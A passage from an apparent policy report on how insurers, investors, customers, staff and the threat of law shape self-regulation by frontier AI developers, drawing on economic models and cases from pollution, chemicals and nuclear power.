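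A data call would give an insurer an estimate of how much a disaster would cost but not how likely it is, and a premium depends on both. In the earlier example, the insurer would learn that an accident could cost $500 billion but not that the chance was 1 in 1,000. An insurer that had excluded AI from its policies could truthfully reply that it would pay almost nothing, so a data call on AI should also cover what insurers would owe without the exclusions.

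Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and could set off others, which would make its losses much harder to estimate than those from an attack on one city. But they argue that insuring terrorism also looked hopeless in 2001, and that market now thrives. The comparison supports the whole programme better than the data call, because the government had already been sharing losses for 14 years before the first data call, and its money probably did more to bring insurers back.

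### What investors can change

Investors can vote for directors, attach terms to their money, put proposals to other shareholders, and use a company's disclosures to decide whether to sell or sue. Their terms can be powerful while a company still needs private funding. According to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a substantial part of the nearly $60 billion that OpenAI had raised by autumn 2025 depended on a proposed corporate restructuring. Investors could therefore press for changes in how a frontier developer was organised. Similar terms could require an outside safety test before each release, and a court could enforce them. But clear examples of investors using their money to delay a dangerous model are hard to find.

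Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, gives outside shareholders very little say. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's stock into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
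| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two exceptions to the founders' control. If most of the founders cannot agree how to cast their 50.1 per cent of the votes, those votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders also lose this special vote once their holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. Until then, a shareholder proposal to delay a model would fail unless the founders supported it, although they own only about a tenth of the company, according to the filing.

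The same arrangement protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to move faster. An investment fund that objected to a delay could not replace the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. They could cite that duty to defend an expensive delay. Whether Anthropic uses this freedom to be careful depends on the founders and the trust.

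Mowshowitz doubts that the trust would be a strong safety check. He reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it, and says it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the head of a global health charity. They have run large institutions, but that experience may not help them challenge a technical judgement about a model.

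Most investors seem willing to accept shares with weak voting rights. Lichtenberg reports that 41 per cent of companies going public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. This gives investors little financial reason to demand more control, though it does not prove that weak voting rights cause high returns.

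### How money pushes for speed

Even a company that can resist its shareholders may need to grow quickly. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic might still have to make those payments if it paused a model. The company also told investors that delaying or withholding a model could hurt its competitive position, and as Mowshowitz understands it, its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI before its rivals do.

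Some of the companies waiting for those payments are also shareholders and possible lenders. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock on 20 November, according to Zinner. Google bought about $10 billion. Suppliers like these can influence Anthropic without a majority of votes by negotiating over equipment and loans. The resulting contracts are enforceable whether their terms favour caution or speed.

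Anthropic called for a global pause in June 2026 even though it had filed confidentially to go public days earlier, as Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted. But the call was conditional on rivals agreeing, so it cost investors nothing until rivals did. Mowshowitz finds the same condition in the later public filing.

### Disclosure and lawsuits

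The law requires a company that sells shares to the public to tell investors about the risks. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) includes a comparison of technology listings, which counts 69,800 words on risks for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. Anthropic warned, among other things, that its models could advance too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

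These warnings carry more legal weight than a blog post. The State of AI, a news site, points out that a prospectus makes a company liable for how it describes the dangers it knows about. The filing also revealed facts that outsiders could not easily have learned, such as the limits of Anthropic's insurance. But a long list of dangers is poor evidence that a company is careful. The law encourages companies to list every danger they can imagine, because a warning weakens an investor's case if things go wrong.

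Disclosure rules also serve investors before anyone else. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticises the filing for disclosing little about risks to the public and argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus for everyone else. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* expects harm from AI agents to affect investors through legal liability and tighter regulation. Shareholders would lose little from an accident that led to neither, unless customers left. Investors' interest in safety therefore depends partly on what courts and regulators are likely to do.

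Shareholders whose votes have little effect can still sue. Abrams (2025) describes how they might use directors' legal duty of oversight to sue them for failing to monitor a company's AI systems. Abrams discusses companies that use systems such as Claude, but the directors of a developer owe a similar duty. The threat of personal liability may make a board ask for better safety reports. But like other lawsuits, these usually come after the damage, and they would not exist without corporate law.

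### What customers and cloud platforms can demand

A bank or hospital that buys an AI model can require the developer to provide test results, report failures promptly, allow an audit or let the buyer cancel if the model proves unsafe. Customers large enough to negotiate can choose these terms, and courts enforce them, so procurement depends less on new legislation than insurance does.

Trout notes that developers can hardly sell to big businesses without general liability and cyber insurance. Some contracts also shift losses back to the developer. According to Sellers, Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities in its filing, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Such a promise gives a developer a strong reason to prevent the harms it covers. More customers may ask for such promises as insurers exclude AI from ordinary policies.

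However, customers mostly protect their own interests. A hospital will want to know whether a model gives wrong advice about drugs, but it has less reason to ask how the developer contains unreleased models. A purchase contract for a finished model would not normally cover accidents like the Hugging Face breach.

Customers may also want fewer restrictions. After a dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, the US Department of War said in June 2026 that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Fortune, 2026). Government procurement belongs on the state governance scale, but a private company could also switch suppliers because a model refused too many requests. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, so a developer can lose a very large customer and keep growing.

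Cloud platforms, which had the most levers in Ansari's study, have more power than ordinary customers. Google's relationship with Anthropic suggests why a platform might hesitate to use that power. Google hosts Anthropic's models, owns part of the company and has agreed to provide up to another $10 billion in financing if certain conditions are met. It could make safety one of its conditions for money or computing power. But it earns more when customers use Anthropic's models more, and it sells its own models, Gemini. If it demanded that Anthropic delay a release, competition authorities might reasonably wonder whether it was trying to protect the public or hold back a competitor.

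### Staff who threaten to leave

Frontier developers depend on a small number of skilled people who can easily find other work. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within days. This is strong evidence that staff can reverse a decision at a frontier developer, but they used their power against the board, which had the most formal authority to restrain the company. Their threat was credible partly because California does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining competitors, a point Trout makes about the whole industry.

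The resignations of autumn 2026 were individual protests about safety. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives". A colleague then publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent. Coxon had joined earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. According to The State of AI, he considered Anthropic's safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Digital Market Reports wrote that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

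It is hard to find a safety decision that these departures changed. The two companies promised evaluators permanent access in the same month that Coxon left, but they were also under pressure from the recent break-ins and the coming White House Accord. A single resignation does a large company little harm and removes someone who might have argued for caution internally. A company would find it much harder to ignore several hundred researchers threatening to leave unless it delayed a model.

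Resignations can still help outsiders who have no access to a developer's internal discussions. An insurer might ask why the head of safety reporting left, and an investor might compare the answer with the company's prospectus. How much former staff can tell them depends on confidentiality agreements and whistleblower protection laws. It may also depend on whether the former staff own shares in the company, since they could lose money by warning the public about it.

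## How self-regulation and the threat of law affect each other

Insurers, investors and customers rely on existing laws. The main objection to a separate axis for private governance is that companies restrain themselves because they fear new laws, and would relax if that fear passed. *Self-Regulation by Associations*, a study of recycling in Europe's plastics and paper industries, examines whether industries need this threat of state action, known as the "shadow of hierarchy", before they will act together. It counts executive intervention and court rulings as part of the threat.

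Self-regulation can also reduce the demand for a law, so that the law is weaker or never comes, which is called forestalling. Threats make the two kinds of governance increase together, because companies restrain themselves more when the state applies more pressure, whereas forestalling means that more restraint leads to less law. Economists and political scientists have looked for both effects in chemicals, freight and other industries with much longer records than AI.

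### Restraint as the price of avoiding a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) put both effects into one model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise a campaign for a law. If they do, citizens and firms both lobby, and the government sets a requirement that reflects the pressure from each side. Firms then make and sell their products.

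Organising is hard for citizens because they have to learn how the pollution affects them, work out which remedies would help and agree on a strategy. Firms are fewer and know their own costs, so the model treats their organising cost as zero. Firms can avoid a law because citizens will accept a somewhat weaker voluntary standard if they would have to organise to get a stricter one.

This simplified example uses invented numbers and assumes that firms don't lobby. Suppose a law would require 10 units of restraint, each worth 10 to the public, and a campaign for it would certainly succeed. The law would be worth 100, but organising the campaign would cost 30, leaving the public with 70. Firms can match that by voluntarily offering 7 units. A campaign would then gain only the remaining 3 units, worth 30, which would just cover its cost, so nobody has a reason to start one.

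If organising costs citizens 120, a campaign is not worthwhile for them even against firms that do nothing, so the firms do nothing. Maxwell and colleagues call such citizens "blockaded".

The model leaves out customers who will pay more for a cleaner product, although Maxwell and colleagues suggest adding them. A rough way to add them is to suppose that customers, insurers and staff together make 4 units of restraint profitable even without the threat of a law. Firms then supply 4 units or the amount needed to prevent a campaign, whichever is greater.

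| Cost of organising | Restraint under the threat alone | Restraint with a market incentive worth 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 30 | 7 | 7 |
| 60 | 4 | 4 |
| 90 | 1 | 4 |
| 120 | 0 | 4 |

Self-regulation is independent of the state only in the last two rows, where the market sets its level. In the rows above, the market incentive exists but has no visible effect. Someone who observed 7 units of restraint could not tell whether it would fall to 4 or to nothing if the threat of law disappeared. The objection to a separate axis is therefore strongest if the market incentive is close to zero, and much weaker if that incentive would sustain most of firms' current restraint.

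Boycotts are one incentive for firms to regulate themselves. In the model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), firms without an active regulator still restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott. Activists gain from this and firms lose.

### Who gains when firms avoid a law

In the simplified example, the public ends up with 70 either way, and the firms keep the whole benefit of avoiding the last 3 units. The public does better in the full model, where voluntary cuts raise the total that citizens would get from a campaign and reduce what they would spend on lobbying. Citizens who still decide against a campaign must therefore be better off than if they had campaigned against firms that had made no cuts. The proof requires that lobbying by one side has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works.

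However, being better off than after a political fight is a low standard. Maxwell and colleagues also show that the fight produces less pollution control than would be best for society, because citizens are numerous and each is tempted to leave the campaigning to others. Voluntary cuts can fall even further below the best level.

Two other assumptions matter when applying the model elsewhere, namely that citizens can see exactly how much restraint firms offer and that firms cannot take it back. The second fits a chemical company that has rebuilt a plant fairly well, but it fits a frontier AI developer less well, because the developer can rewrite its safety policy. If firms can withdraw their restraint once a campaign has dissolved, the public may have to organise again.

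Firms also face a free-rider problem, because each would like its rivals to make the cuts that prevent a law. They still make some cuts, because at low levels each firm knows that a campaign will start if it fails to do its share. But firms that agree on a common level, for instance through a trade association, can prevent a law in cases where firms acting separately could not. Maxwell and colleagues therefore favour letting competitors coordinate on pollution limits, provided the condition about lobbying holds.

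Having fewer firms makes such agreements easier, but it does not necessarily lead to more restraint. Maxwell and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that voluntary cuts were more common in industries with many competitors. Their explanation is that the number of firms also affects how strict a law would be, and so how much restraint is needed to prevent one.

### Why a likelier law can produce less restraint

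The discussion so far has assumed that every campaign succeeds. In *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, Lyon and Maxwell (2004) modeled campaigns that sometimes fail and found that a higher chance of a law can either increase or reduce self-regulation.

An example in the same invented units shows why. Organising costs 10, and each extra unit of restraint costs the firms more than the last: 2 units cost them 2, 8 units cost 32 and the full 10 cost 50. Firms compare the cost of preventing a campaign with the average cost of doing nothing and risking one.

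| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Restraint needed to prevent it | Cost of that restraint | Average cost of doing nothing | What firms offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 2 | 2 | 6.25 | 2 |
| 1 in 2 | 8 | 32 | 25 | 0 |
| Certain | 9 | 40.5 | 50 | 9 |

When a law is unlikely, a little voluntary restraint by firms is enough to keep citizens from campaigning for it. When the law is certain, firms will have to act anyway, so they may as well act voluntarily and spare everyone the campaign. In between, preventing a campaign takes nearly as much restraint as the law would require, while firms still have an even chance of avoiding the law altogether, so they take the risk and don't self-regulate. In this example, that middle range disappears once the cost of organising a campaign rises above about 15.

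Lyon and Maxwell suggest that this could produce a cycle as an issue matures, in which companies self-regulate early, do less for a while, and then self-regulate again shortly before a law arrives. Anyone who looked only at the middle period would see self-regulation shrinking as the threat of law grew.

Firms may also be unsure how much a campaign would cost its organisers. In one of Lyon and Maxwell's simulations, this uncertainty raised voluntary restraint from 64 to 74 per cent of what the law would require, because firms began to guard against an unusually well-organised opponent. In another, where campaigning was cheap on average, uncertainty lowered restraint from 90 to 78 per cent, because deterring every possible opponent became too expensive and firms deterred only the weakest.

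This may explain why companies show restraint even when no law seems near. Lyon and Maxwell point to the Chicago Climate Exchange, whose 28 founding companies promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 4 per cent by 2006 although the Bush administration opposed compulsory limits. But their model includes no motive except the threat of law, so it can show only that a distant threat might have been enough, and pressure from customers or staff might have been enough too.

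### Toxic chemicals in American states

Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on a change in American law. In 1986 Congress required manufacturers to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, and the public first saw the figures in June 1989. Citizens no longer had to find out for themselves who was polluting. If the model is right, this should have made a campaign more likely and led companies to cut their releases.

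Total releases of 17 important chemicals fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992. The Montreal Protocol, the international treaty on the ozone layer, already covered two of these chemicals, although Maxwell and colleagues describe the 17 as unregulated at the time. The two made up less than 15 per cent of total releases in 1988, so they cannot account for most of the fall.

A national decline could have many causes, so Maxwell and colleagues also compared states. They measured the threat of regulation by the share of each state's population that belonged to two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Because pollution might affect how many people join, they used membership rates predicted from other factors, such as education and voting. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases per dollar of industrial output and larger reductions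 over the period.

Release rates also became more alike in every state except Montana. Maxwell and colleagues take Montana's exception as a sign that campaigning was still too costly there. One state is weak evidence for that, since a few unusually dirty plants could have produced the same pattern.

Membership in environmental groups is also an imperfect measure of the threat of law, because a state with many Sierra Club members probably has more customers who care about pollution, more employees who complain about it and more neighbours willing to sue. Maxwell and colleagues cite studies which found that reporting companies lost stock market value on the day the first figures were published, and that those that lost the most later cut their releases by more than others in their industries. Investors may have feared new laws, but they may equally have feared lawsuits or seen waste that better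 managers would have avoided.

The evidence supports the idea that organised citizens make companies pollute less, but it cannot show how much of their influence comes from the prospect of a law. It is also harder to credit private pressure because the disclosure that started it was compulsory. The government set no limit on these releases but forced companies to reveal them.

### Joining a voluntary programme to please the regulator

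In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to reduce their releases of 17 chemicals voluntarily. Its 33/50 programme aimed to cut releases from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Companies that missed the targets faced no penalty. The EPA eventually invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 joined.

In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) studied about 320 manufacturing firms that the EPA had invited in 1991 to join a voluntary pollution reduction program. Roughly half joined. Firms that had recently faced more inspections or enforcement actions under clean air law were more likely to join. One earlier enforcement action raised a firm's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points, after controlling for its size, industry and other characteristics.

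Firms in states with more Sierra Club members were also more likely to join, which fits the idea that they wanted to head off new laws. This result depends on the statistical adjustments, because in the raw figures the firms that joined came from states with slightly lower Sierra Club membership on average. The enforcement result is more robust, since its direction is the same with and without the adjustments.

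The EPA had promised that joining the programme would bring no relief from normal enforcement, but Innes and Sam found that participants got some. Before the programme, inspectors visited about 32 per cent of participants' plants in a typical year and 25 per cent of non-participants'. Afterwards, the figure fell to 30 per cent for participants and rose to 28 per cent for non-participants.

A single programme thus produced both links between state and private governance. Strict enforcement encouraged firms to volunteer, and volunteering then earned them lighter enforcement. The threat also differed from the one in the economic models, because these firms had reason to fear inspectors applying existing law, whether or not Congress passed a new one.

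Researchers disagree about whether 33/50 reduced pollution. Between 1991 and 1995, average releases fell by 50 per cent among participants in Innes and Sam's sample and by 34 per cent among non-participants, and they conclude that the programme helped. An earlier study reached the same conclusion, but according to a later one, the effect disappears after accounting for the general downward trend. Critics have also said that firms joined because they had already made most of their cuts. Innes and Sam's figures weaken this criticism, since participants had reduced their releases by 18.5 per cent between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5 per cent for non-participants. Those earlier reductions also show that firms could cut their releases substantially without joining the programme.

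### European threats, and one that backfired

European research gives the objection its clearest support. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) studied environmental self-regulation in two industries and found that the threat of government action had prompted it. Their 2007 working paper reports that once the industries had headed off legislation, they carried out their promises under only weak supervision. One industry performed better than the other, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to market incentives.

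In the terms of the simplified example, the threat raised restraint to 7 at the start. When it faded, each industry drifted towards the level its own market would support. If Héritier and Eckert are right, whether a scheme begins may depend on the state, and how well it works five years later on customers and costs. A planner could then infer little about a scheme's strength in 2030 from the political pressure that created it. But this evidence comes from only two industries, which differ in many ways besides their markets.

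The threat of law can also come too late to help. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer 2012), a London School of Economics paper, traces an attempt to standardise freight containers in Europe. The international shipping container wastes space when loaded with European pallets, so road, rail and water carriers had developed their own containers, most of them incompatible. In the mid-1990s a group of companies that combined road and rail transport began to write a common standard. By May 1997 they had a preliminary agreement on two sizes, one of which would hold up to 33 pallets, compared with at most 25 in the comparable international container.

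The European Commission tried to speed things up in 2003 by proposing to recognise the group's design as an official European standard. It also hinted that it would promote the design with further laws if the industry did not adopt it. The Commission would not say what those laws would be, but rumours spread that it might allow tax breaks for the new containers or phase out the old ones, and the industry took the threat seriously.

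Carriers that had ignored the work now had a reason to join it. Canal operators complained that many barges could fit only three of the new, wide containers side by side instead of four. Shipping companies wanted a narrower design. The original group lost its majority on the standards committee, which never held a vote.

Opponents also lobbied politicians. Member states' governments dropped the proposal from their agenda after one round of discussion. The European Parliament supported it, but asked for a width that would fit into ships and no longer suit the pallets the design was meant to fit. In March 2008 the Commission withdrew the proposal, having already permitted a 45-foot container that the design's opponents preferred.

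Meyer concludes from this that companies do not all dislike regulation, because a law can help one at the expense of another, and that the early agreement was possible only because the companies most likely to object were absent. The threat of law brought them in and gave them a Parliament and a council of governments where they could block the result.

The case weakens the idea of a shadow of hierarchy less than Meyer suggests. The group had not finished a standard in the six years between the preliminary agreement and the Commission's threat, so the project may already have been in trouble. If the group had finished the standard, the carriers who later objected could have ignored it. The threat exposed a conflict that a voluntary standard would have faced eventually, although some carriers might have come to accept the standard by then.

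The economic model is limited because it assumes that all firms are identical and want the same thing. The threat of a law should work best when the law would hurt every firm in an industry. It is likely to divide the industry when the law would favour some firms over others. For example, a rule restricting open-weight models would favour developers that keep their weights private.

### How a modest programme weakens the demand for a law

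Self-regulation can forestall a law only if people who want the law change their minds when they see the industry act. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this for environmental rules in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. They told participants about companies' voluntary programmes and measured how much regulation the participants still wanted. Relatively modest programmes reduced support for much stricter laws in all three groups.

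The result for activists and officials is more surprising than the one for voters, who may know little about an industry and take its promises at face value. People who work on environmental policy have more reason to ask whether a modest programme is enough.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. An industry that wants to avoid a law therefore has a reason to recruit every company to an undemanding programme, even if a stricter one with fewer companies would prevent more harm. That incentive reinforces the tendency of large groups to settle for what their least careful member will accept.

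These experiments measured what people wanted, not what legislatures do. A voluntary programme that weakens public support for regulation may make no difference if lawmakers were never going to act, or if an accident changes people's minds a month later. But the experiments can isolate a programme's effect on opinion, which the pollution data cannot. Nobody could observe the campaigns that citizens in the American states had decided against, whereas Malhotra and colleagues could compare people who had heard about a voluntary programme with similar people who had not.

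Demand may have dropped because citizens judged correctly that part of the problem was solved and that the rest did not justify a fight, as in the model, or because they gave the companies too much credit. Malhotra, in an article for Stanford's business school (2019), describes firms as trying to signal that they are dealing with a problem and that burdensome regulation is unnecessary. If firms signal that they are doing more than they are, the proof that the public gains no longer applies.

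Maxwell and colleagues quote a March 1995 newspaper report that six of Wall Street's biggest securities firms had agreed to tighten their controls on privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets) to head off legal restrictions. Congress exempted most such contracts from regulation in 2000 and imposed much stricter rules in 2010, after the financial crisis. The firms' promise was only one influence, and lobbying and the politics of the time may have mattered far more. But if self-regulation did help to delay the law, its effect lasted for years and ended abruptly after the crisis.

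### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

Two American industries each set up a self-regulation programme after a disaster, with very different results. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, which required its members to adopt codes on safety and pollution. For many years the programme had no outside inspectors and did not punish members that ignored the codes.

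Responsible Care seems to have done little to reduce pollution in that period, and may have increased it. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that members' plants released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants owned by non-members. Poor performers may have joined to improve their reputation, though Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for that.

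The programme may still have been useful to its members. Maxwell and colleagues note a report that Union Carbide used Responsible Care as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. That would be the worst form of forestalling, because it would reduce the pressure for change without making the air cleaner.

The nuclear industry acted faster. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, some borrowed from other operators, to inspect each plant, and shares its ratings with the industry's chief executives.

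INPO could rely on several kinds of pressure that Responsible Care lacked. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, could shut a plant down. The industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership. Every operator also knew that another accident anywhere might close all the plants, hence the title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees describes how the commission closed Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, in 1987 after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's managers for years without much result. After the closure, INPO put its case to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

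The Peach Bottom case suggests that INPO's inspectors could find problems but needed the commission's power to get them fixed. The commission also seems to have benefited from INPO, whose experts could judge a plant's management in more depth than a check against federal rules could. In this industry, strong private and state governance appear to have supported each other.

INPO's separate effect is hard to measure because every operator belonged, which left no non-members for comparison, and because the commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The contrast with chemicals therefore partly reflects a difference in the evidence available. Still, both programmes began under the threat of new laws, and the threat did not determine how strict they became. Inspection and the consequences of failing it probably explain more of the difference in strictness.

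### Why the sign depends on timing

The link between state and private governance can thus be positive or negative, even within one industry. In the simplified example, where the market incentive is worth 4 units, organising at first costs 120, there is no law, and firms supply 4 units of restraint. A disaster then makes people angry enough that organising costs only 30. Firms raise their restraint to 7, and there is still no law. If people lose interest, restraint falls back towards 4, unless the firms have built it into their equipment. If the firms misjudge the public's mood and offer too little, a campaign succeeds and the law requires all 10.

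In this story, voluntary restraint rises and falls with the threat of a law but not with the law itself, because the 7 units of voluntary restraint are the reason there is no law. A researcher who compared industries shortly after a disaster would find self-regulation strong where statutes were weak. One who returned after several laws had passed might find both strong, as in nuclear power, where operators kept inspecting one another under a strict regulator. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* offers a model that fits a negative relationship, in which the United States makes more use of self-regulation and activism and Europe makes more use of public regulation. That relationship does not show what would happen to self-regulation in the United States if the threat of a law disappeared.

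The state governance scale does not count a mere threat of law. Planners would therefore classify a future with strict companies and almost no AI law as a mixed world whether those companies were responding to their customers or to a bill that Congress was about to pass. A successful threat would create exactly this combination, so the objection is wrong if it means that such a world cannot exist, but it may be right that the world would not last. In the example, 4 of the 7 units of restraint would remain after the threat ended, but planners could not tell that from the current level of restraint.

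## Whether AI companies' commitments have followed state pressure

If AI companies restrain themselves only because they fear the state, their commitments should grow when governments press harder and shrink when the pressure eases. Companies have made joint safety promises since July 2023, and American policy has changed direction more than once in that time, which provides a short record to check this prediction against.

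In the table, state pressure means anything a government does to make AI companies more or less careful. It covers requests and threats, so it is broader than state governance, which includes only enforceable rules.

| Date | Change in state pressure | What companies did | Same direction? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Up: the White House seeks safety pledges | Seven sign in July and eight more in September | Yes | Companies already did some of what they promised |
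| May 2024 | Up: Britain and South Korea seek commitments at the Seoul summit | Sixteen promise to publish safety policies | Yes | Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies |
| January 2025 | Down: President Trump revokes President Biden's order on AI | The 2023 pledges stay in place and more companies publish policies | No | The Seoul deadline in February; EU duties due in August |
| July to September 2025 | Up: EU duties begin and California passes a safety law | Most leading American developers sign the EU's code of practice | Yes | Signing is a convenient way to meet a legal duty |
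| February 2026 | Down: federal pressure has eased over the past year | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Yes | Competition; a model close to a threshold |
| February 2026 | Down: the Department of War demands fewer limits on military use | Anthropic keeps two limits | No | Principle; staff and customers who valued the limits |
| September 2026 | Mixed: Senate talks stall, but the White House arranges the Accord | Six companies sign | Unclear | The summer's security incidents; planned share sales |
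| Summer to December 2026 | Up: the administration reportedly asks for a pause in cryptography research | Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their findings but announce no pause | Partly | The findings could help attackers |
| December 2026 | Up: a White House task force seeks dates for the Accord's measures | The six companies agree to them | Yes | They had already promised the measures |

Five of these changes support the objection and two contradict it. But every row has at least one other plausible explanation, and in some cases the other explanation is better.

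### Promises made at a government's request

Governments asked for the 2023 pledges and the Seoul commitments, and 15 or 16 competitors would probably not have signed the same text otherwise. This is good evidence that companies respond to governments, but weaker evidence that they respond to threats. When a government invites rivals to sign together, each company learns that the others are making the same promise, and none has to organise a meeting that might worry competition authorities. A company that already wanted to be more careful would accept such an invitation even if it thought a law unlikely.

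Competition and a new model close to a threshold explain the timing of Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause better than the loss of federal pressure does. Trump had revoked Biden's order 13 months earlier, and Congress had passed no law to replace it, but a company that kept the promise only out of fear of federal action would have had little reason to wait that long. Pressure was also growing in California, where a safety law had taken effect eight weeks before the change. The lack of a federal law may still have mattered indirectly, because a law that bound every developer would have weakened Anthropic's argument about careless rivals.

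### The policies of 2025

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a safety policy, even though Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January. This seems to suggest that companies' commitments do not depend on state pressure. However, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first policies that February to meet a deadline set for the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February. They had accepted the deadline while Biden was still president, at a summit in Seoul organised by two other governments.

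Several governments were also preparing laws. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models were due to begin in August 2025. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a strict safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), proposed a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies disclose more about their safety practices and outsiders check what they disclose. It also noted that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills on published safety protocols and annual outside audits. Companies therefore had reason to think that a written safety policy might soon be compulsory in several places, regardless of federal policy.

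The companies had little to lose by leaving the 2023 pledges in place, since they could ignore a pledge without penalty and withdrawing one would have made headlines. Wang and colleagues' evidence ends before the revocation, so it cannot show whether compliance fell afterwards.

### Laws that enforce a company's own policy

Since 2025, governments have begun to give company safety policies legal force. California has done so through Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and New York through the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The EU's AI Act is compulsory, but its code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act.

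| Rules | Main duties for the largest developers | Penalties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
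| EU code of practice | Write a safety framework, assess each model against it, report the results to the AI Office and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators | None for leaving the code, but breaking the AI Act can bring a fine | Published in July 2025; the Act's duties began that August, and its timetable allowed fines from August 2026 |

The main duties in SB 53 apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU code, while xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show that it complies with the EU AI Act in another way.

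Laws like SB 53 belong partly on the state governance scale and partly on the private one. The state requires a company to have a policy and follow it, and can fine a company that does not, but the company still decides much of what the policy requires. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that crosses a threshold until an outside reviewer approves its safeguards, and another promises only to weigh the risks before release. Both can comply with SB 53. If both then release a dangerous model without a review, only the first has broken its policy. The two developers get the same score on the state scale because the same law covers them, so only a private scale can distinguish them.

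A law that fines companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep their compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies, which may let them make more ambitious promises without risking a fine. SB 53 also allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a developer could legally withdraw a promise to pause.

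No public evidence links SB 53 to Anthropic's February decision, and fear of the fines is an unlikely motive. By Mowshowitz's figures, the maximum fine of $1 million is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The law probably has more effect through disclosure, since a company that weakens its policy must now explain the change publicly.

### The Accord and a blocked Senate bill

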